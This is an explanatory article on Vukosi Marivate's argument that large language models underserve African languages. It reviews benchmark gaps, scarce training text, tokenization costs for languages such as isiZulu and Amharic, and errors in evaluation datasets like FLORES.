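# Vukosi Marivate on how large language models handle African languages

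## Marivate's work and his argument in outline

Vukosi Marivate is a South African computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the computing field that deals with human language, mostly for African languages. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued in lectures, interviews and articles that general-purpose models, which companies release for every task and many languages at once, serve speakers of African languages badly. He says Africans should test these models themselves and also build their own.

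Marivate is professor of computer science at the University of Pretoria, where he holds the chair of data science funded by Absa, a South African bank. He also leads a research group there called Data Science for Social Impact and directs the African Institute for Data Science and AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists him as a co-founder of the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly African conference on machine learning; Masakhane, a research network for African language technology; and the company Lelapa AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed him to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts. The members' term runs to February 2029, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Maluleke (2026) reports in *Meet Vukosi Marivate* that South Africa's communications minister also put him on the panel that is redrafting the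 country's AI policy.

Marivate has a commercial interest in local models through Lelapa AI, which he co-founded. The company sells language technology, including Vulavula, a tool that translates, transcribes and analyses English, Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho, according to the news site Context. It builds tools for banks and telecoms firms, according to the BBC's *Lost in translation* (September 2025), and *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that it was preparing to sell outside the continent. If African governments and firms take Marivate's advice and buy locally, Lelapa AI stands to gain. Global companies also fund his projects, though they do not have the same reason to like his conclusions. Google gave $1 million to support African-led research at his institute, and Meta helped to pay for African Next Voices, a speech-recording project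 whose South African part he led.

### What a model learns from

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In training, the program receives a stretch of text, predicts the next piece, and compares its prediction with the actual next piece. It then adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right piece a little more likely. Over an enormous number of repetitions, it learns spelling, grammar and a good deal of factual knowledge, since all of these improve its predictions.

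A language model learns English or isiZulu from its training text rather than from rules written by programmers. What it can do in a language therefore depends heavily on how much of that text is in the language and what subjects it covers. Some abilities carry over between languages (a model does not have to relearn arithmetic for each one), but it has to learn isiZulu vocabulary and idiom from text in isiZulu or, at best, in closely related languages.

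Researchers call most African languages "low-resource", a term outsiders easily misread. In *Vukosi Marivate Is Giving African Languages a Voice in the AI Revolution*, a 2026 interview for bird story agency, Marivate explained to Ndede that it means a language has little digital text and few tools, not that it has few speakers. IsiZulu has more than 10 million speakers in South Africa but about 11,000 Wikipedia articles, while English has 7 million articles.

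In *African languages for AI*, an October 2025 article, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare trace that shortage to decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government. They argue that the label describes what institutions have done to a language, and that a different policy could change it.

### Counting to ten in 2023

The argument's best-known anecdote comes from Jade Abbott, who founded Lelapa AI with Marivate and others. According to MIT Technology Review's *This Company Is Building AI for African Languages* (2023), Abbott asked ChatGPT to count from 1 to 10 in isiZulu and got results that were "mixed and hilarious". Abbott then asked it to translate some isiZulu sentences into English, and the answers were not even close.

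An undated article on the website Treeshake, *Breaking Down AI's Language Barriers*, gives the count in English as "one good, two good, three four". It carries Marivate's byline but refers to him in the third person, as "Professor Vukosi Marivate", so the wording may well be an editor's. The article also uses the present tense, which is misleading because the anecdote dates from ChatGPT's first year and OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since.

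Abbott, Dossou and Mbuya had already gone beyond anecdotes and run two tests, which they described in *Comparing Africa-centric Models to OpenAI's GPT3.5*, a post that Lelapa AI published on 9 February 2023. ChatGPT did not yet have an API, so they used GPT-3.5, a closely related model that had not been trained for dialogue.

One test measured how well models could find dates and the names of people, places and organisations in isiZulu text, after each model had further training on the same data. GPT-3.5 scored 87 out of 100, and AfroXLMR-Large, a model geared to African languages, scored 91.5. AfroLM, which has 236 million parameters compared with GPT-3.5's 175 billion, scored 86.3.

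The other test was translation, scored by BLEU, which measures how much a program's wording overlaps with a human translation. From isiZulu into English, GPT-3.5 scored almost zero and a translation model named M2M100 scored 38. GPT-3.5's score surprised Abbott and colleagues, so they looked at individual sentences. In one, GPT-3.5 had turned a statement about Tanzania's renewable energy law into one about South Africa's membership of international bodies.

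Abbott and colleagues took this as proof of the value of "context-specific AI work". Their results establish the narrower claim that in early 2023 a much smaller specialised model could match or beat a famous general one in isiZulu. They acknowledge that M2M100 was not an African model, and they attribute its lead to its being built for translation, while GPT-3.5 was built for general use. On the name-finding test the gap was a few points, and GPT-3.5 beat one of the three Africa-centred models. The post came from a company with specialised models to sell, but the tests used public data, so anyone could rerun them.

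Marivate also objects to the idea that African AI began with ChatGPT. "The African AI ecosystem had not been waiting," he told Ndede. Lelapa AI could publish its comparison about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared because public African test sets already existed: MasakhaNER 2.0, with names marked by hand in 21 African languages, and MAFAND, with translated news in 20.

The dates support Marivate's account. The Deep Learning Indaba started in 2016 according to Ndede, or 2017 according to iAfrica, at least five years before ChatGPT. Masakhane followed in 2019 and now has more than 3,000 members. In the abstract for his July 2022 lecture, *Riendzo ri lehile*, Marivate already presented several years of work on data collection and modelling for South African languages. He told Rutgers University, where he earned his doctorate, that the Indaba's founders had concluded that government, business and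 academia were not going to fill the gap.

### Four linked claims

Across these years the argument comes down to four claims.

1. Models do worse in languages that lack digital text. In his inaugural address of August 2025, as reported in the University of Pretoria's *Beyond the symbols*, Marivate set English's 53% share of internet content against 0.02% for local African languages.
2. Translating from English is not the same as writing in the language. Someone who writes in isiXhosa, he told Ndede in 2026, writes "in a way that touches culture, geography".
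3. Users cannot see where quality drops. People who find a service reliable in English may assume that it works equally well in their own language, a danger he raised in the same 2026 interview; in October 2025 Marivate and colleagues had written that without their languages in AI "we can't trust or verify its answers".
4. So Africans must test these models and build their own. In March 2026 he explained on the programme behind Business Talk's *Prof Vukosi Marivate on building AI in Africa and shaping global governance* why the capability has to exist within Africa if the technology is to reflect local realities.

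Marivate argues that a shortage of text is only part of the problem. Developers could make up for a shortage by running a few billion words of English through a translation program and training on the output, but the resulting isiXhosa text would still be about what English speakers write about, in the way they write about it.

His own practice is less strict than that. With Tshephisho Sefara he created TextAugment, free software that enlarges small datasets by methods such as swapping words for synonyms. Users have downloaded it more than 286,000 times. He concedes that a synonym may not fit the context. He seems to regard artificial text as a stopgap rather than a mistake, though it is unclear how much of the data shortage it can make up.

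The claim about users would explain why commercial pressure might not fix the problem, since customers do not complain about errors they cannot detect. But counting to ten is a poor illustration, because any isiZulu speaker would have spotted that failure at once. A better example is a fluent answer with one wrong detail about a medicine or a loan. Such errors could become a greater concern as models improve and their obvious mistakes disappear.

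If text is missing, translation is no substitute and errors stay hidden, then somebody should collect text and test models in African languages. It does not follow that Africans must do this work, since Google could hire isiZulu speakers to do both. That conclusion needs a further premise about control, which Marivate put most openly to Forbes Africa in 2026, in remarks that iAfrica reports. If people do not build up their own capability, he said, "it is somebody else doing it on your behalf, for their own reasons."

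No benchmark can settle that, because it is about who decides. He also has a more practical reason, that people learn to build better by building. Both reasons would still hold if Gemini or GPT beat every local model in every African language. Such a finding would refute the claim that global models serve these speakers badly, which is the part of his argument that evidence can test.

### What he stressed, and when

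In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Marivate spoke at Rutgers. In the flyer for the talk, *African Natural Language Processing (NLP)* (2022), Critical AI @ Rutgers complained that large language models concentrate on English and other "western" languages. According to Coundouriotis (2023) in *Augmenting the Data*, Marivate warned that the debt from neglecting languages would grow and become harder to repay without an effort to catch up. He also pointed out that within South Africa, English dominates and Afrikaans, a distant second, outcompetes nine widely spoken indigenous languages.

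In 2024 he spoke more about people and resources. According to his research group's summary, DSFSI's *Prof. Vukosi Marivate at ICML 2024*, he described African researchers who lack annotated data, money and computing hardware at a large machine-learning conference in July. Princeton University's *A New Agenda for African Languages x AI* (2024) announced his lecture on 19 September, which dealt with community building and with technology that respects the communities it is for. A week later he gave a memorial lecture at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. According to the notice, it was to cover both his university group's academic work and Lelapa AI's commercial work.

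Also in 2024, he made his bluntest statement, telling Rutgers University that chatbots were "just interacting in English" and were "erasing all of the identity that Africa has". His point about English is now dated. Okeke (2026) reported in *From Swahili to Yoruba, AI Is Taking African Languages More Seriously* that by March 2026 Google had extended its AI search features to 13 African languages, though availability in a language is little evidence of quality.

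Marivate gave his inaugural address, his first formal lecture as a full professor, on 26 August 2025, according to Maluleke, who was in the audience. The university's report gives the date as 26 August 2024, but this must be a mistake, because the same report includes attendance figures for the 2025 Indaba. Princeton was also still calling Marivate an associate professor in September 2024.

In the address, Marivate returned to the debt he had described in 2022, comparing it to a high-interest credit card that becomes more expensive to repay the longer one waits. This time he also proposed a response. He argued that researchers should work with the data they have, then expand it, then protect it through licences that leave some control with the communities it came from. He also wanted them to organise across disciplines ("assembling our armies") and get working tools to the public.

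A month later he spoke to the BBC about the release of African Next Voices and focused on what a culture loses through exclusion. "Language is access to imagination," he said, adding that if the technology does not reflect a group's language, that group "risks being left behind".

By 2026 he was talking mainly about agency and evaluation. His UN appointment had given him a reason to talk about who governs AI, and he told Forbes Africa that if everything accrues in one place, "we are just spectators". He acknowledged to Ndede that Africa still depends heavily on technology from elsewhere, and called for investment and public procurement to change that. He also said the next phase of his research would measure how well existing large language models perform in African languages. According to an undated lecture abstract from the University of Michigan's African Studies Center, he thinks standard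 scores often miss meaning and cultural context, so the communities who speak a language should help decide what counts as a good result.

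## How missing data and tokenization put African languages at a disadvantage

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or texts with a scoring rule, and AfroBench is one of the widest for African languages. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (*AfroBench*, 2023) combined 22 datasets covering 64 languages and 15 tasks, from sorting news by topic to school arithmetic, and have since added results for newer models. Ojo's affiliations include Lelapa AI.

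A smaller version of the benchmark compares English with 14 African languages on seven tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 85.1 out of 100 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, averaged 80.6 and 43.5. The two models were less than five points apart in English but more than 22 apart in the African languages, so a buyer who compared them only in English would not see how much worse Gemma did in the African languages.

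*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) lists scores for a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on the same seven tasks: 81.0 in English and 67.0 across the 14 African languages. The gap is smaller than GPT-4o's, but mostly because the English score fell. GPT-4.1 scored almost 17 points lower than GPT-4o on English knowledge questions, probably more because of how the test parsed its answers than because of gaps in its knowledge. Meta's Llama 4 scored 11.2 on those questions, below the 25 or so expected from guessing among four options.

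The gap between English and African languages also varied widely by task. GPT-4.1 was nearly as good at recognising what a user wanted in African languages (84.4) as in English (87.8). Its score dropped from 82.4 to 59.9 on arithmetic problems and from 73.1 to 47.3 on translation. Azime and colleagues point out that translation requires a model to write in the language as well as understand it.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and Ojo and colleagues found that scores in African languages generally rose from one version to the next. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the gap in late 2026, though they are useful for studying its causes. They also cover only languages that have test sets. Even within AfroBench, 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets, and most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages do not appear.

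### How little text there is

In June 2025, Azime and colleagues counted 341 active language editions of Wikipedia, 53 of them in African languages. English accounted for just over 10% of Wikipedia's more than 65 million articles, while the 53 African languages together accounted for less than 5%.

Web data is more lopsided. FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages for training language models, has more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English. Russian makes up 13.3% of it and French about 7%, while African languages make up less than 0.5%. Azime and colleagues count Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as African languages, and one of these two ranks first on each list, with Afrikaans second on both. Languages such as isiZulu or Setswana therefore have an even smaller share. These counts also depend on software that detects each page's language, and that software makes mistakes.

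Models tend to score higher in languages with more text. In AfroBench, Swahili had the most web text of the 14 languages, over 2.4 gigabytes, and the best results. Wolof had the least, about 5 megabytes, and the worst results. Azime and colleagues ranked the 14 languages by the amount of text in FineWeb2 and by GPT-4o's performance relative to English. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, the two rankings matched at 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. They advise caution because the comparison covers only 14 languages.

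Google's Gemini 2.0 did well at sorting Amharic texts but much worse at translating into Amharic. Azime and colleagues suggest this may be because of how models split Amharic script into tokens. They attribute a low score for Yoruba to known faults in the test sentences.

When a language is scarce enough in the training text, a model may not even reply in it. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many languages and used a language detector to check which one it answered in. It usually answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but with Fon, Sotho, Oromo, Bambara and several others it often switched to English or failed in some other way. A detector that is weak in Fon could have marked some good answers as failures, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern.

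Developers also need labelled data, in which people have marked the right answers, and even a very widely spoken language can have little of it. Hausa has about 120 million first-language speakers and 80 million second-language speakers. *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Hausa language technology that Marivate co-authored, describes one study of automatic summarising that relied on ten news articles, and a dataset for detecting online threats that has about 800 posts. Such data is valuable where it exists. On AfroBench tasks with training data, smaller models fine-tuned (trained further) on that data beat the prompted large models by about 11.5 points on average.

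### African Next Voices

Marivate's largest contribution to filling the gap is in speech. African Next Voices recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with funding from the Gates Foundation and Meta. According to the University of Pretoria, the South African part was to collect 3,000 hours in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Xitsonga, Setswana, Sesotho, Tshivenda and isiNdebele for speech recognition and synthesis.

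In their October 2025 article, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare explain that such collections matter because developers who leave a language out of the data also exclude its speakers from the product. This is close to literally true for speech tools, since a telephone service that cannot recognise Tshivenda is useless to a caller who speaks nothing else. For written language, many speakers get a worse product rather than none, as the AfroBench scores show.

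Recording people makes sense for languages that people speak every day but seldom write online, though it produces little text. Split evenly, the project's 9,000 hours would give each language 500 hours. At 100 words a minute without a pause, full transcripts of those 500 hours would contain 3 million words, or roughly 20 megabytes. That is about four times the Wolof text behind the AfroBench comparison and less than a hundredth of the Swahili text. The project could greatly help speech recognition, but it cannot supply the amount of text that large language models learn from.

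### From words to tokens

Tokenization puts African languages at a second disadvantage before a model begins to work on an answer. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and the model processes those tokens.

Developers usually build a tokenizer before they train the model. In the most common method, a program starts with single characters, or with bytes, the units computers use to store characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this, treating each new token as a piece, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5. The vocabulary is then fixed. Each token gets a number, and the model works with those numbers.

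If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens. An isiZulu word that rarely appears in the sample doesn't get its own token, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces.

The structure of isiZulu makes this worse. In *ngiyakuthanda*, "I love you", *ngi-* means "I", *-ya-* marks the present tense, *-ku-* means "you" and *-thanda* means "love". The word changes with the person and tense, so a single verb has many forms, most of them rare in any sample. A tokenizer may also split the word in the wrong places, such as the middle of *-thanda*, and the model then has to learn that several different sequences of fragments contain the same verb. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between the structure of such languages and the mainly English and European text used to build tokenizers.

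Researchers other than Marivate have done most of the measurement of this problem. The University of Pretoria's report of his inaugural address covers missing data at some length but does not mention tokenization. In a Hausa survey he co-authored, Muhammad and colleagues write that tone marks and other diacritics "often lead to suboptimal tokenization", and they also list Hausa's complicated plurals and many dialects as difficulties. They take this from earlier studies and did not measure it themselves.

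### What the extra tokens cost

Researchers measure splitting by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, calculated it for 20 African languages, mostly with FLORES, a set of sentences that translators have put into about 200 languages. Eleven tokenizers went into the main comparison. Somide then divided each language's fertility by that of English to get a tokenization premium:

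premium = (tokens per word in the language) ÷ (tokens per word in English)

GPT-5's tokenizer uses 1.22 tokens per word for English and 2.75 for isiZulu. The ratio to English, called the premium, was 2.26 for isiZulu and had a median of 1.88 across the African languages. In all 209 combinations of language and tokenizer on FLORES, the African language needed more tokens than English.

At the median premium, a text that takes 1,000 tokens in English takes 1,880 in translation. Companies charge developers by the token, so the bill rises by 88%, and a model that writes one token at a time takes 88% longer to produce an answer. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once, also fills up sooner. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as 68,000 tokens would in English.

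Somide also estimated the cost of a chat service that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output. At June 2026 prices for GPT-5, the service would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $412,000 in isiZulu.

These sums are correct only if a text has the same number of words in every language, but isiZulu writes "I love you" as one word, *ngiyakuthanda*, and Setswana writes the equivalent parts as four, *ke a go rata*. Suppose a tokenizer uses three tokens for the English sentence, four for the isiZulu and five for the Setswana (the numbers are invented). By Somide's formula, isiZulu has a premium of 4 and Setswana one of 1.25. Yet the isiZulu text costs only a third more than the English, while the Setswana text costs two thirds more.

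Sesotho follows the same spelling convention as Setswana, and its premium in Somide's results is only 1.40. Somide attributes the low figures for some Bantu languages, which include isiZulu and Sesotho, to their simpler word structure. For Sesotho, the spaces seem a likelier reason. A text's real cost relative to its English version is the premium multiplied by the ratio of its word count to the English word count. If an isiZulu translation has 30% fewer words than the English, its relative cost is 2.26 × 0.7, or about 1.6, and the chat service's bill rises by about 60% instead of 126%. Somide acknowledges that word counts can inflate fertility for languages like isiZulu but does not correct for this in the cost tables.

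Spelling alone cannot explain the results for other scripts. Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, had a premium of 7.36 with GPT-5's tokenizer, and the same 30% reduction in words would still leave it above 5. A tokenizer with few tokens for a script falls back on single bytes, and an Ethiopic character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

Companies can reduce the token premium. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on much more multilingual text, and the average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya fell from 9.26 to 3.24. The premium for Amharic was lower still in Google's Gemma 4, at 2.47. But a larger vocabulary alone is not enough. Gemma 4 has the largest vocabulary in the comparison, yet its premium for N'Ko, a West African script, was 8.73, compared with 5.96 for Qwen 3, a Chinese model with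 a much smaller vocabulary.

A developer in Johannesburg or Addis Ababa who uses somebody else's model cannot change its tokenizer and can only switch to a different model. The choice of model makes an enormous difference for Amharic and a smaller one for African languages written in the Latin alphabet, where the average premium ranged from 1.77 with the best tokenizer to 2.26 with the worst.

### Whether more tokens mean worse answers

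When text is split into more tokens, users pay more and have less room in the context window. It is harder to establish whether the splitting also makes a model's answers worse.

Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on five subjects, including mathematics, geography and law. They could calculate fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for ten of the models. They fitted a straight line for each of these models on each subject, and accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 cases. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

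All 50 tests show the same pattern, but they are not independent, because the same languages appear in every one. If a model does badly in a high-fertility language for any reason, the pattern will recur across subjects and models. Ten of the 12 firm results come from the four smallest models (Aya 23, Phi-4, Pixtral and Qwen 2.5), and none come from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1.

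Somide looked for the same relationship using GPT-4o's published AfroBench scores in 15 languages and did not find one. The correlation between premium and accuracy was 0.04, practically nil. Some of the languages show why:

| Language | Tokens per word | Premium | GPT-4o accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 69.1 |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 1.52 | 37.0 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 1.54 | 74.4 |
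| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 63.6 |
| isiZulu | 2.75 | 2.26 | 63.2 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 59.3 |

Wolof and Swahili have almost the same premium, yet GPT-4o scored twice as high in Swahili, which has several hundred times as much web text. Amharic has by far the highest premium in the table but still scored 22 points higher than Wolof. Somide concludes that the amount of training text drives accuracy and that the premium mainly affects cost. The two studies disagree less about GPT-4o than their main conclusions suggest, because none of Lundin and colleagues' five results for that model remained significant after the correction either.

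A shortage of text could produce the link between high fertility and low accuracy in *The Token Tax*, even if splitting words into more tokens did no harm. A language that is rare on the web gets few tokens of its own when developers build the tokenizer, which raises its fertility. The model also sees little of the language in training, which lowers its accuracy. When Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented the paper at a workshop in March 2026, they called fertility a reliable predictor of accuracy and blamed much of the performance gap on tokenization. In the revised text, they say only that fertility and accuracy are associated. They accept that they cannot separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce text.

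Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, give another reason to doubt that tokenization sets a firm limit. OpenAI's o1 scored 90.6 in English and averaged 75.6 in the African languages, a gap of 15 points, compared with 26 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison because R1, a reasoning model, uses the same tokenizer as V3, which is not a reasoning model. R1 averaged 67.1 in the African languages, 13 points more than V3's 54.0, even though both models split words in the same way. R1 still scored almost 23 points lower in the African languages than in English.

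Splitting words into many tokens may still do some harm. Somide's 15 languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they don't include N'Ko or Tigrinya, where splitting is severe. Multiple-choice questions also require very little writing, and a model that has to assemble Amharic words from fragments may struggle more when it writes. The low translation scores are weak evidence of this. Token counts don't measure whether words are split in sensible places. Hausa has the lowest premium in Somide's main results, which seems to contradict the survey Marivate co-authored, but the survey's complaint is about tone marks, which ordinary written Hausa omits.

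A proper test would hold the training text constant and change only the tokenizer. The closest work in this literature is by Ndomba and colleagues, summarised in the Hausa survey. They found that tokenizers made for a particular African language worked better than multilingual ones for sentiment analysis and news classification. A tokenizer trained on Swahili even worked better on Hausa tasks than one trained on Hausa, which Muhammad and colleagues take as a sign of deep links between the two languages. But Swahili and Hausa belong to different families, and a larger or cleaner sample of Swahili text could have had the same effect.

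## Faulty tests, and the risk to people who rely on untested models

A model's score in Hausa or isiZulu can mislead because the test itself contains bad Hausa or isiZulu. Marivate wants people who speak a language to design and check its tests, and two studies he co-authored give practical reasons for this. The earlier study, from 2024, concerns FLORES, the set of translated sentences used for most of Somide's token counts. Errors in FLORES can spread to other tests because, as Azime and colleagues note, researchers also used it to make SIB-200, which tests sorting by topic, and Belebele, which tests reading comprehension.

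### Wrong reference translations

To test a translation program on FLORES, researchers give it an English sentence from Wikipedia and compare its output with a human translation, called the reference. For the first version, evaluators checked a fifth of each language's references, and a score of 90 out of 100 was enough to pass.

Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, describe a closer check. Volunteers reread the references in their native languages against the English and corrected what they found wrong. They were students and researchers in computing and linguistics. FLORES has a development half, for use while building a system, and a test half, for final scores. The number of sentences that needed correction varied a lot:

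| Language | Development half (997 sentences) | Test half (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
| Xitsonga | no figure | 83 (8.2%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |

The Hausa figures look odd because both halves come from the same project, yet the development half appears to have nine times as many faulty sentences as the test half. Perhaps the volunteers corrected almost every flaw in the development half but only the worst sentences in the test half. The size of the corrections fits that explanation, at about 19 edits per 100 words in the development half and 40 in the test half. If so, the test half, which researchers use for final scores, still contains a good deal of bad Hausa.

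The Hausa references also had the most serious kinds of errors. They often had plain *b* and *d* in place of the standard Hausa letters *ɓ* and *ɗ*, and they contained translations of names that should have been left unchanged. The American organisation Planned Parenthood became *Iyayen Tsararru*, literally "planned parents". Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that a program had produced many of the sentences. They compared the sentences with Google Translate's output and found few exact matches, but several of the same wrong word choices.

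The errors in Northern Sotho were mostly small, such as misspellings, missing spaces and English loanwords where the language has its own term. A more serious one made a girl called Nadia both the baby and the patient in a sentence about a Caesarean section. The Xitsonga translators left "Type 1" in English when translating "Type 1 diabetes". In isiZulu, January appeared under three different names. The correctors also made a mistake, swapping the Northern Sotho and Xitsonga translations of "I know them" in an appendix to their paper.

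An error in a reference translation can lower the score of a correct translation, as one isiZulu sentence shows. The English describes a protest that moved up Whitehall, a street in London. The FLORES reference translates the street's name as *Odongeni Olumhlophe*, roughly "at the white wall", but the correct form is *e-Whitehall*. The translation score BLEU counts the single words and runs of words that a translation shares with the reference. A program that writes *e-Whitehall* therefore gets no credit for that word or for any run that includes it, while one that makes the same mistake as the reference gets full credit.

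Abdulmumin and colleagues did not rescore any translation system, so the effect on published results is unknown. They scored the old references against the corrected ones, as if a translation system had produced the old text. On the BLEU scale, where an identical text would score 100, the old references scored between 56.6 for the Hausa test half and 76.3 for the isiZulu development half.

Those scores cover only the sentences that needed correction. If the other sentences are about the same length, the edits amount to roughly one word in eight across the Hausa development half, one in twenty across the isiZulu test half, and fewer than one in fifty for Northern Sotho and Xitsonga. Errors on that scale could reverse the order of two isiZulu systems with similar scores, but they could hardly explain a gap as large as the 26 points between GPT-4.1's translation scores in English and in African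 languages.

FLORES has similar faults in other languages. For *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a linguist who speaks Yoruba checked 57% of the Yoruba text in the first version of FLORES. The linguist found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks, which matter because tone distinguishes many Yoruba words.

### Web text under the wrong label

To find isiZulu text on the web, developers use language identification programs, which guess the language of each page or line. They sort the text by those guesses before they train a model. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate the guesses are. More than eighty annotators marked which lines of real web pages were in their language. The finished set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties, though only 78 of these have at least 100 lines.

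Marivate is one of the study's 97 authors. The organisers offered authorship to everyone who labelled at least 100 documents, so the study is weaker evidence of his own thinking than the FLORES corrections are.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight identification programs on the new set and on five older ones. They scored each program by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses lines in a language or puts that language's label on other text. GlotLID, the program with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on FLORES and 68.6 on the web lines. AfroLID, a program for African languages, fell from 67.9 to 43.5. The best score on the web lines was 79.3, from CLD2, which recognises only 68 of the 109 languages.

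The two test sets cover different languages, which may explain part of the drop, but accuracy is also likely to be lower on web text. FLORES consists of clean, professionally translated sentences, while web pages contain slang, menus and mixtures of languages. For many rare languages, developers train these programs mostly on the Bible. Testers often measure accuracy on the Bible too, which makes the task much easier than it is on the web.

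If a program labels a Xitsonga page as isiZulu, the Xitsonga collection loses a page and the isiZulu collection gains one that doesn't belong. Wrongly added pages are worst for rare languages because there is so much other text to mislabel. Suppose, using invented page counts, that a collection of web pages has 1,000 in Tshivenda and 10 million in other languages. A program finds 900 of the Tshivenda pages and wrongly labels 0.02% of the rest as Tshivenda, which was GlotLID's average error rate of this kind for African languages. The Tshivenda collection would then contain 900 correct pages and 2,000 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of it would be in other languages.

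General-purpose models are no better at this job. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a sample from all the test sets. It nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but scored far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

The new test's makers acknowledge that it is unlikely to include languages that existing identification programs do not recognise. They used those programs to find pages for people to label, because nobody could search the whole web by hand for a language such as Tshivenda. Some volunteers also ran out of pages to label. The true accuracy of these programs on the rarest languages remains unknown.

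### Translated tests and locally written ones

The web lines in CommonLID also differ from FLORES because people originally wrote them in the language, rather than translating them into it. The FLORES examples support the distinction Marivate drew in his interview with Ndede, since even a perfect isiZulu translation of them would still be about a London street and an American organisation. A model could pass such a test with very little information about the subjects isiZulu speakers would ask it about.

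Translated tests take less work to make, though, because somebody has already written the questions and checked the answers. They also let researchers compare languages. If a model scores 80 in English and 50 in Hausa on the same questions, the gap cannot be due to the questions, provided the translation is good. A low score on a separate test written by Hausa speakers may only mean that its questions were harder. AfroBench's comparison of English with 14 African languages would make little sense without shared questions.

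Marivate's own work reflects this trade-off. For a 2025 paper listed on his page in the ACL Anthology, an archive for research on language technology, he and a colleague used a language model to translate two English benchmarks into Setswana.

*Afri-MCQA* (2026) combines some of the strengths of both methods. Native speakers wrote about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs on the cultures of 12 African countries, in 15 languages, and also wrote every question in English. The questions are about pictures, and people can put them to a model in writing or recorded speech. A team at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, created the test. The university's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026) gives a later count of 16 languages and says the subjects include a Setswana beaded garment and a Ugandan snack brand.

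With this design, researchers can separate two kinds of failure. A model that cannot identify the garment in either language lacks the cultural knowledge, while one that can identify it only in English has the knowledge but cannot use it in Setswana. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, got almost none of the open-ended questions right when the questions were in an African language. Control experiments that tested language skill apart from cultural knowledge also showed large gaps between English and the African languages.

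*Afri-MCQA* weakens the claim that only translated tests allow comparison between languages, because it lets researchers compare English with each African language. It is less useful for ranking African languages against each other, since a question about a Ugandan snack and one about a Kenyan monument may differ in difficulty. It also took more work to make than a translation would have, because native speakers had to write and record everything.

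### Idioms, proverbs and graders

Idioms are an obvious example of what translated tests can miss. In *Exploring Culture-related Idioms in Tshivenda*, Mafela argues that idioms reflect a people's life and attitudes, and that speakers must master them to be considered competent. Ndede reports that Marivate's group is examining how models understand idioms and proverbs in African languages, including isiZulu and Tshivenda. The study is not among his papers from 2023 to 2026 in the ACL Anthology, so for now it can be cited only as planned work, not as evidence for his argument.

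Other researchers have published tests of this kind. *ProverbEval* (2024) includes multiple-choice questions on proverbs in Ethiopian languages, with instructions in English and in the local languages. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) compares 19 models on figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic and checks how they translate an expression and whether they can pick out its meaning.

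In *BRoverbs* (2025), every commercial model averaged more than 95% on matching Portuguese proverbs to short stories, which suggests that language models can handle proverbs. Portuguese has far more digital text than Tshivenda, and a model's training data may include many explanations of a well-known proverb. A low score in Tshivenda could therefore come from the shortage of text rather than from a particular difficulty with proverbs. Multiple-choice questions also overstate models' ability, because recognising a proverb among the options is easier than using one properly.

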